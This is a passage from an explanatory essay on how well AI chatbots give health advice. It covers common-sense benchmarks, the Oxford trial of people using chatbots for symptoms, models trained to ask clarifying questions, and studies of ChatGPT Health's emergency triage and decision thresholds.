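| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has no body, still did about as well as people. The models' most common error was excessive caution, in which they applied a requirement that was no longer there. A medical chatbot with this fault would send too many people to hospital but would still get full marks on a test containing only emergencies.

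Questions like the original one, in which an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. Across the ten models tested, 73% of answers to these questions were correct when the requirement applied, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on these questions. On average, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

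These results come from versions that were available in July 2026. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with distracting numbers added. Opus 4.7 avoided the trap 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%. The researchers had selected tasks that made a strong model fail, so these figures exaggerate how often such errors occur in daily life. Companies have since released newer models that neither study covers. A correct answer to the original question would now prove little, since the models may have learned it from the many articles about it.

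### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

Wu and colleagues believe that models usually have the common sense they need but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had pointed out that a task was impossible but helped with it anyway, then asked about the underlying fact without the distracting details. More than 90% of the answers were now correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had already noticed the problem in every case. The experiment doesn't show what went wrong when a model gave no sign of noticing, which happened with Opus 4.7 on 31% of the tasks.

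In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) separates the possible causes more directly by putting the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of several conditions. Claude never answered correctly without other instructions. Adding facts about the user, including the car model and where the car was parked, raised the score to 30%. Stating the goal helped more on this question. The score rose to 85% when Claude had to set out the situation and the task before recommending anything.

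The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which the same instructions produced 100 correct answers out of 100 when used alone. Inside a longer prompt like those in commercial products, they produced no correct answers out of 20 in one version and six out of 20 in another. Only two of those six answers also mentioned that the car had to be there.

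Li and colleagues found little benefit from similar instructions on their paired questions. They tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement, which was small. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine that an important resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 far more likely to apply requirements that did not exist, and barely changed its score on the questions where they did exist. Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling models to check whether a task is possible, but all of their tasks were impossible, so they could not have detected this side effect.

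### Can a model do without a body?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that language models lack grounding but argue that they can often get around the problem. Models learn from text written by people who had contact with the world, and patterns in that text reflect how the world is, so a model can correctly report that Paris is the capital of France without any contact with Paris. But on this account, the model has no independent way to check what it has learned, and it may produce a plausible falsehood as readily as a truth.

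Human advisers also rely heavily on knowledge gained from others. Few doctors working today are likely to have seen many cases of bromism, and those who treated the man consulted poison-control specialists. Floridi and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosopher Guy Dove that human knowledge depends partly on language, which lets people think about things they have never seen or touched. Dove accepts that this ability builds on bodily experience. How much of that experience an adviser needs probably depends on the question. Checking whether two drugs interact takes almost none, but judging a stranger's description of an odd sensation may take a lot.

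Many models now train on images as well as text, but the evidence that this improves their agreement with people about words is mixed. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of 3,611 English words on six senses. GPT-4o, which handles text, images, sound and video, was no closer to the human ratings than the older GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 can also process images, and both models are now old. Chlapanis and colleagues mention earlier work in which training on images improved agreement with people for concrete words but hardly helped with abstract ones.

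A clear photograph of a rash gives an adviser current information about the patient, even if the adviser has never had a rash. Floridi and colleagues argue that a photograph is only another record and gives a model no experience of what it shows, but this may not matter to a person seeking advice.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a program can ground its symbols by acting in a digital environment and learning from the results, much as programs have mastered chess and Go. They concede that physical intuition may require a body but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. That concession matters more for advice than for their own argument, because someone asking how to lift a heavy patient needs an adviser with good physical intuition. The digital grounding they propose also depends on feedback, and a chatbot that recommends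 a treatment rarely finds out whether the patient recovered.

### Would a body have prevented the bromide poisoning?

Lack of bodily experience is a poor explanation for the bromide advice. People know that sodium bromide is poisonous because others studied its effects and wrote them down, not because they have tasted salt. The man had sixty years of bodily experience and still used the chemical for three months. A later version of ChatGPT also had no body, but it did ask about the user's goal.

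A missing fact explains more. If the man asked only what could replace chloride, the model may not have known that he meant to eat the substitute. Floridi and colleagues have a formal definition of a safe answer that fits this situation. Let h be a person's situation, including what they want to know and why, and let P(h) be the set of statements that a well-informed person could support from reliable sources in that situation. Several situations can lead people to type the same message m. An answer is safe for all of them only if everything in it belongs to

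⋂ P(h), taken over every situation h that could have produced m.

The symbol ⋂ means that only statements found in every set remain. "Try sodium bromide" may be reasonable for someone choosing a cleaning product, but not for someone cooking dinner, so it is excluded. Hardly any specific recommendation suits both people. The model can explain which substitute suits which purpose, or ask what the substitute is for. Once the user replies "for my food", far fewer situations remain and the model can give a definite answer. This definition does not involve bodily experience, although Floridi and colleagues believe that the lack of it makes some errors inevitable.

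The missing fact and the missing question are connected, because an adviser has to ask to find out what the user has not volunteered. ChatGPT 3.5 did not ask when the treating doctors tested it, but nobody knows what the man typed. If he mentioned his diet, the model had the crucial fact and failed to use it, as models do with the car wash.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would collect several dozen substances that are useful for one purpose and dangerous for another, avoiding bromide because it is now too well known. They would put each question to current models in four ways:

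- with no purpose stated;
- with the dangerous purpose stated, such as eating;
- with the harmless purpose stated, such as cleaning;
- with no purpose stated, but with an instruction to ask about it first, after which a researcher replies with the dangerous one.

If stating the dangerous purpose prevents most of the errors, the model lacked a fact. If instructing the model to ask works equally well, it could have obtained that fact itself. Errors that persist once the model knows the purpose would suggest that it lacks other knowledge or doesn't use it, and Jo's method of making it state the goal could help show which. The harmless version guards against the mistake that Li and colleagues identified, because without it a model that rejects every chemical would look like a good adviser.

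To test whether a body matters, the researchers should also give the typed questions to pharmacists and to people without medical training, without letting them ask anything back. Both groups have bodies, but only the pharmacists have medical training. If the untrained people avoid dangerous answers much more often than models do, ordinary human experience is probably the reason. If only the pharmacists do well, their training is the more likely reason. If even the pharmacists give dangerous answers until they are allowed to ask about the purpose, being able to ask matters more than experience or training.

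Such an experiment would not cover everything a body does for an adviser. A pharmacist who is close enough to see a customer with back pain, and thinks to look, can notice that he is shivering, a possible sign of a kidney infection, even if she has never had one herself. A camera could supply part of that view, but a typed conversation contains only what the customer has noticed and decided to mention.

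## Why do people get worse advice than the model can give?

A chatbot can give a worse answer to a patient's own message than to a complete account of the same illness. A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, measured this difference.

### How the Oxford trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten short cases, each about a person who falls ill in everyday life. The illnesses included a brain haemorrhage, gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. They revised each case until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions to consider in each case. Every case included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which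 details mattered.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The Command R+ chatbot searched the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two cases, and each group produced 600 responses.

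For each case, participants chose a course of action and named all the medical conditions they thought relevant. The course of action had to match the doctors' choice exactly. Only one of the conditions had to be on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. The researchers also gave the full text of the cases directly to the models and asked them to do the same two tasks.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was no worse at choosing what to do and was better at naming conditions, succeeding in more than 40% of cases according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious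 the cases were.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances of a match. The control group also had the NHS website, which is a good alternative, and people without such a website might gain more from a chatbot. Even so, the trial is strong evidence that a model's score on complete cases overstates the help people get from it.

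### Where the good advice went missing

The researchers searched the conversations for the conditions each chatbot mentioned. Comparing these with the answers the models gave on their own shows how much was already missing from the conversations before the participants decided anything.

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Chatbot mentions one in conversation | Model alone picks the right course of action |
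|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers included one. Participants therefore passed on a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations where the chatbot had mentioned it:

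0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.345.

Incomplete messages help explain why the chatbots did worse in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones case mentioned severe stomach pains but not where or how often they occurred, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Other people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One held back a detail to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

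The chatbots also made mistakes. Two based their answers on a minor term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This is unsurprising, since someone who could reliably recognise the right diagnosis would have had less need to ask. One participant relied on the chatbot's apparent confidence, but some people corrected a chatbot. When Llama 3 misread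 the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right answer.

### Two descriptions of one haemorrhage

One of the ten cases was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints two participants' conversations with GPT-4o about it. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room and over-the-counter painkillers. The other participant also had a stiff neck and could not stand the light, but said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever". GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room.

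Only one of the two participants mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of a haemorrhage. GPT-4o therefore had good reason to treat that message as more alarming. A doctor reading the other message would have asked how the headache began. Press reports have nevertheless presented the two messages as nearly interchangeable. The Express Tribune (2026), for example, contrasts a "terrible" headache with the "worst headache ever".

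The advice to rest was still dangerous because meningitis can also cause a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and it needs emergency treatment however the headache starts. GPT-4o named meningitis in its answer to the second participant, so it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it for the first.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Testing a model on real people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would have revealed the same problem. One was to give the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA collection. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

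An exam question already contains the relevant facts, often in medical language, so the model does not have to get them from a patient, and no patient has to decide whether to believe the answer. Across cases, exam scores were also largely unrelated to how well people did, though this finding is less certain because some conditions had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single answer could change the score by 17 percentage points.

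The other method uses a language model to play the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o each case and told it to use everyday language, act as if it had no medical knowledge and not invent symptoms. In 300 conversations with the same three models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, much better than real people did.

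Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none. Bean and colleagues fitted lines to see whether cases that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a case, people did too. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing the course of action. For naming conditions, they were close to zero or slightly negative, with wide margins of error.

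A likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole case in its input and can report any part of it accurately. It may also draw on medical knowledge that it has been instructed to ignore. *ProMed* (2025), which describes a method for training models to ask medical questions, checks its simulated patients for relevance (whether they answer the question) and factuality (whether they keep to the facts of the case). They scored highly on both, whereas real patients often don't answer the question or keep to the facts.

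*VeriSim* (2026) addresses this problem by adding communication difficulties to simulated conversations. With these difficulties added, the score of Meditron-70B, a medical language model, fell from 78.4 to 62.8. Human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism, which is encouraging, but conversations that look realistic may not predict how well actual users will do. Checking this would require comparing the simulations with real people working on the same cases.

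### Have newer models closed the gap?

The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, including one from OpenAI that the company has since phased out. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times*, in a report republished by The Star, that current models answer health questions significantly better. More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the 2024 models already did that well when given the full case. Newer models may do better by communicating differently. According to OpenAI's data, current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. The report does not give the earlier version's rate, so even the new rate could be low.

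The participants' situation also limits the results. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. A person with real stomach pain knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to describe it well, but may also be frightened or too embarrassed to mention something important. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. However, the control group had the same cases and pay, so low effort does not easily explain why chatbot users did no better.

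Another randomised trial compared a language model with a symptom-checking app, which typically leads the user through a series of questions. The share of correct decisions about what care to seek rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good app but did not change with the language model. This suggests that people can benefit from medical software when it guides them through giving the facts.

A much larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, used a 2025 model. Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran it from April to July 2025 and enrolled 6,360 people, who used either DeepSeek or a search engine to assess common illnesses. The trial was also designed to compare people's assessments when using the model with their own unaided first guesses, the model's answers alone and doctors' assessments, so its results would help show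 whether the gap has narrowed. The Oxford researchers plan further studies in other countries and languages.

It is unclear whether newer models have closed the gap for real users, but benchmarks from 2026 show that missing facts still make models much less accurate. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave three models clinical cases with either limited or full information and had them answer without asking questions. Their accuracy was 0.58 to 0.69 with limited information and 0.86 to 0.91 with full. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that missing key information raises diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points, even in leading models.

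### Models that ask before they answer

People disagree about whether users or chatbots should close the gap. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) argues for teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools. Bean told the *New York Times* that users should not have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. Teaching could help people mention more, but a short lesson cannot tell them which symptoms matter for an illness they have never heard of.

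Researchers test whether a model asks good questions by withholding part of a case. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which the model receives an incomplete case and at each step either asks for more information or gives its final answer. The number of questions is limited, so the model must choose them carefully and recognise when it has enough information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds the option of passing the case on instead of deciding.

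If every headache in such a benchmark is caused by a haemorrhage, a model can score well by always guessing haemorrhage. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* therefore considers whether a benchmark includes several cases that begin with the same information. When it does, a model can do consistently well only by finding out which case it has. A short list of answer options is also a problem, because a model may pick the right one without asking anything useful.

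Telling a model to ask questions isn't enough. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* notes that this instruction made diagnoses worse in the MediQ study. A poor question can bring in irrelevant detail, and facts that arrive one at a time may be harder for a model to combine. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models did much worse when they received information over several turns than all at once.

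Developers can instead train models to ask better questions. One approach scores each question by how much uncertainty its answer removes. If the possible illnesses have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, a standard measure of uncertainty is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …).

When two illnesses are equally likely, H is 1. A question that settles which one the patient has reduces H to 0, while a question about eye colour leaves it at 1. A question's information gain is the amount it is expected to reduce H. *ProMed* rewards models during training for questions with high information gain. It also uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, which is useful in medicine because two symptoms that reveal little separately may reveal a lot together. *When and What to Ask* (2026) instead uses rubrics to train models to ask for clarification.

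To test the idea, Sayres and colleagues at Google first interviewed 33 Americans as they used chatbots to explore their own health questions. Participants valued being asked for details, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. One early version of the chatbot asked four to ten questions before answering. The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they called Wayfinding AI, to seek missing context.

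In a randomised comparison, 130 people used both Wayfinding AI and the ordinary model, without knowing which was which. They rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, better tailored to their situation and more efficient, so most people did not seem to find its extra questions a waste of time. But the two chatbots had different screen layouts, which may have affected the ratings, and the researchers did not measure whether the advice was correct.

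User ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions like those patients ask. The physicians' ratings clearly separated better chatbots from worse ones, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions, yet were more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes.

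*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial under way in Pakistan, will measure accuracy. Lahore University of Management Sciences began it in July 2026 and aims to enrol 220 people and finish in July 2027. One group uses ordinary GPT-4o. The other uses a version that must ask clarifying questions before listing the possible conditions, their likelihood and what care to seek. If this version does better, the trial will not show whether the questions or the clearer answers caused the improvement. It also won't show how newer models perform.

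Clearer answers could matter as much as good questions. A relevant condition was mentioned in 69% of the Oxford conversations, while the models alone reached 95%. Suppose good questions had closed that gap, but participants had still repeated a relevant condition only half the time one was mentioned. Fewer than half of their answers would have included one. The chatbot also has to make clear which of its suggestions matters most and why.

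### When a question does more harm than good

Every question takes time, and a user who faces too many may give up before reaching the advice. In an emergency the delay itself can be dangerous. A question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change the recommendation. Let C₀ be the expected cost of the best advice the chatbot can give now, C₁ the expected cost after it hears the answer, and k the cost of asking. The chatbot should ask when

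C₀ − C₁ > k.

One participant reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. Suppose that 10% of people with these symptoms have a haemorrhage, and that missing one is 100 times worse than a needless trip to hospital. The chatbot could first ask whether the headache began suddenly. If 90% of people with a haemorrhage say yes, as do 10% of the others, about 1.2% of those who say no still have a haemorrhage. For people who say no, staying at home would do as much harm on average as 1.2 needless trips, while going to hospital would do about as much as one. The best advice is therefore to go to hospital whatever the answer, so asking the question only delays that advice.

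The result depends on how bad a miss would be. If a miss were only ten times worse than a needless trip, the same question would cut the expected harm from 0.9 to 0.19, because most people could safely stay at home. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in training models on information gain alone. A question that separates a cold from hay fever can remove as much uncertainty as one that separates a migraine from a haemorrhage, though the second matters far more.

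Wayfinding AI shows its best answer so far in a separate column beside its questions, so a user who stops answering halfway through still has some advice. For the person with the stiff neck, that column would need to recommend emergency care from the start.

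## Do models recognise an emergency, and why do some recommend waiting?

Patients often leave out facts that a chatbot needs, as the Oxford trial showed. But a chatbot can also recommend the wrong level of care when it has all the important facts. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

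In February 2026, a study in *Nature Medicine* reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Two later papers tested other models on the same written cases, and each gave a different explanation of what had gone wrong.

### Sixty cases and a choice of four letters

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describe a test that they began two days later and finished on 11 January. They had written 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, which made 60 vignettes, or short written cases. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history. The other added measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

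- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians had already agreed on the right answer for each case. They accepted only one letter for half of the cases and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half.

The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This produced 16 versions of each vignette and 960 messages in total. In every message, they told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information supplied and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

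Among the cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health was correct 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. It did much worse with minor problems (35%) and emergencies (48%). Of 480 answers, 119 were too urgent and 43 were not urgent enough, but 33 of those 43 concerned emergencies, when delay can be fatal.

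### Thirty-three answers about two illnesses

The 52% figure comes from 33 wrong answers out of 64. Those 64 answers covered only four vignettes, in 16 versions each, and the vignettes described only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In all 33 wrong answers, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

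Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. The patient, aged 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen was low and blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and in one answer it wrote that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening".

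Adding laboratory results seems to have made ChatGPT Health's advice about ketoacidosis worse. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms and history. It recommended waiting in 5 of the 16 versions that also included laboratory results confirming the diagnosis. Its explanations correctly named ketoacidosis but described the patient's normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

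One of the journal's reviewers told Ramaswamy and colleagues that four emergency vignettes were too few for such a prominent claim. In response, the researchers tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It answered all 128 messages correctly. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies among its users.

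The same reviewer noted that the figure of 960 messages made the test sound larger than it was, since most of the variations made little difference to the answers. Sixteen nearly identical messages about one asthma attack show how consistently ChatGPT Health handled that attack, but reveal little about other emergencies.

Another reviewer suggested that models drift towards the middle of the scale because medical extremes are rare in the text they learn from. This may help explain why ChatGPT Health sent so many people with minor problems to a doctor, but not why it did so well on strokes, which are also extreme cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues also suggest that it recognised emergencies with classic signs but struggled when the danger lay in where the illness was heading. In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution,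 Ramaswamy says that the tool had trouble "where the danger is not immediately obvious". This better fits its good results on strokes and poor results on asthma, though two illnesses are not much basis for a general explanation.

### When a relative plays the symptoms down

In half of the messages, the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Psychologists call the influence of such a remark anchoring. The remark's effect depended on how clear the case was.

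In cases with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual recommendation for 32 of 240 messages that contained such a remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 that did not (3.3%), a fourfold difference. The study's abstract gives an odds ratio of 11.7, which comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same case. It does not mean that answers changed 11.7 times as often.

Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their abstract that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but they counted only 21 such changes among the 40 changed answers, a total that includes the eight without a remark. The remark seems to have made the advice less stable without reliably making it less urgent. Almost all of the answers also stayed within the range the physicians had accepted.

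When a case had only one right answer and the patient needed care within 48 hours, the remark made no reliable difference to under-triage. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 112 such messages with a remark and 20 of 112 without one. Race, gender and barriers to care had no reliable effect either, although the study was too small to rule out an effect.

### What happens when the format changes?

According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, an OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. People do not usually ask a chatbot to answer with a single letter or forbid it to ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that their clear, complete messages probably made the task easier than it is in real life, so the true error rate would be at least as high.

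In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to test how much the format mattered. They used models other than ChatGPT Health, which was not available to them in Australia.

The first experiment used 17 new cases. In one, about an asthma attack, the researchers changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in 25 of 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 of 25 to 25 of 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Across all 17 cases, accuracy was 63.6% under the exam-style rules and 70.1% when the models received ordinary messages and could answer freely.

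An earlier version of the paper reported only this experiment, and its title attributed the result to the format, "not model capability". The second experiment gave a different result, so the researchers changed their title and conclusions.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave six models the original 60 vignettes in their plainest version, without a relative's remark or a barrier to care, and compared four formats. The first was the exact original prompt. The second kept the original wording but removed the rules about how to answer, so the models could answer freely. The other two rewrote each case as a message a patient might type, with the same facts, and asked for either a free answer or a single letter. A physician checked these messages. Two language models then converted each free answer into a letter for scoring.

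This time, free answers to the rewritten messages were slightly less accurate overall (78.7%) than answers to the exact prompt (81.8%) or single-letter answers to the rewritten messages (84.4%). The differences were much larger for the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many answers recommended going to the emergency department immediately, with a range where the two converting models disagreed. It leaves out the format with the original wording but no answer rules, which had an overall accuracy of 80.6% and an under-triage rate of 35% for the four emergencies.

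| | ChatGPT Health, original prompt (16 versions) | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's message, free answer | Six models, patient's message, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
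| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The 52% and 17% figures are not a fair comparison because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the plainest version of each vignette. ChatGPT Health missed one of those four plain versions, or 25%. Its accuracy on all 60 plain versions was 80.0%, about the same as that of the six other models.

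### Is "get seen today" a missed emergency?

Every free answer counted as a miss had been converted to C, not A or B, so the 50% rate is less alarming than it looks. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. For asthma, they recommended seeing someone within hours.

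The four-letter scale has no option between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the converting models had to record "today" as C. They also had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore what the patient should do if things turned out differently. By a rough automated count, 60% of the free answers made emergency care depend on information the model did not have.

Whether such advice is safe depends on what the patient does next. Someone without a ketone meter who reads the whole answer should go straight to hospital, but someone who remembers only "see a doctor" may book an appointment for the next morning. Neither the original study nor the replication observed patients, so nobody knows how often each would happen. The physician who reviewed 23 of the free answers rated 20 as safe, but that is one person's opinion of a small sample.

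The two experiments produced opposing results partly because they used different cases. In the first experiment, models recognised a new asthma attack in all 25 free answers, whereas none of the 12 free answers to the rewritten message about the original symptoms-only attack received a D. The first experiment also changed several things at once, including how much information the patient gave. Even the second cannot show that models gave identical advice in every format, because the researchers collected a new answer each time. Asking a model for a letter may change its recommendation as well as how people score it.

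A single reassuring sentence from a relative can change the advice of at least some models, even in a clear emergency. Using the original prompts, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions without the relative's remark but in only one of the eight with it, a larger effect than the remark had on ChatGPT Health. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

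### How likely must an emergency be?

Suppose a doctor believes a patient has a 20% chance of needing emergency care. Whether the patient should go to hospital depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to make an unnecessary trip. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) call this comparison the cost ratio.

The rule from the ibuprofen example applies here too. Let p be the probability of an emergency and R the cost ratio, and count an unnecessary trip as 1. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × R and going to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − p, so it is better to send the patient when

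p > 1 / (1 + R).

The patient with a 20% chance gets opposite advice, depending on R:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of hospital | Advice at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Wait |
| R = 5 | 17% | 1.0 | 0.8 | Go to hospital |

An adviser who recommends waiting may therefore understand the illness well. Among 100 patients like this one, telling everyone to wait would miss 20 emergencies, and sending everyone to hospital would cause 80 unnecessary trips. Doctors can estimate those numbers from medical knowledge, but they can't use it to settle which outcome is worse. Staff at a crowded city hospital and a parent alone with a sick child at midnight might reasonably disagree about that.

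### Do models rank patients well but draw the line badly?

To separate medical judgement from the choice of threshold, Yamin and colleagues asked models two questions about each vignette. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation, and for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department in another. They tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

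They used a score called AUROC to measure how well the probabilities separated emergencies from other cases. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen other case, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The four models in the main comparison scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

A high AUROC does not guarantee good advice. A model that gave every emergency a probability of 12% and every other patient 5% would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but if it sent people to hospital only when the probability was above 50%, it would miss every emergency.

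Yamin and colleagues believe that something like this accounts for much of ChatGPT Health's poor result. In the original study, it caught about 48% of emergencies and sent roughly 10% of non-emergency patients to the emergency department. The other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, but unnecessarily sent 12% to 28% of non-emergency patients. They missed fewer emergencies partly because they sent patients to the emergency department more readily overall.

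Like the original study's results, the high AUROC scores depend on only two illnesses, because the 64 emergencies in the main analysis come from the same four vignettes. Yamin and colleagues ran a second analysis that added the textbook emergencies and counted as emergencies the cases where either C or D was acceptable. The scores were lower, at 0.88 to 0.94, but still good, and they are more convincing because they cover many more illnesses.

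### Can people tell a model which mistake is worse?

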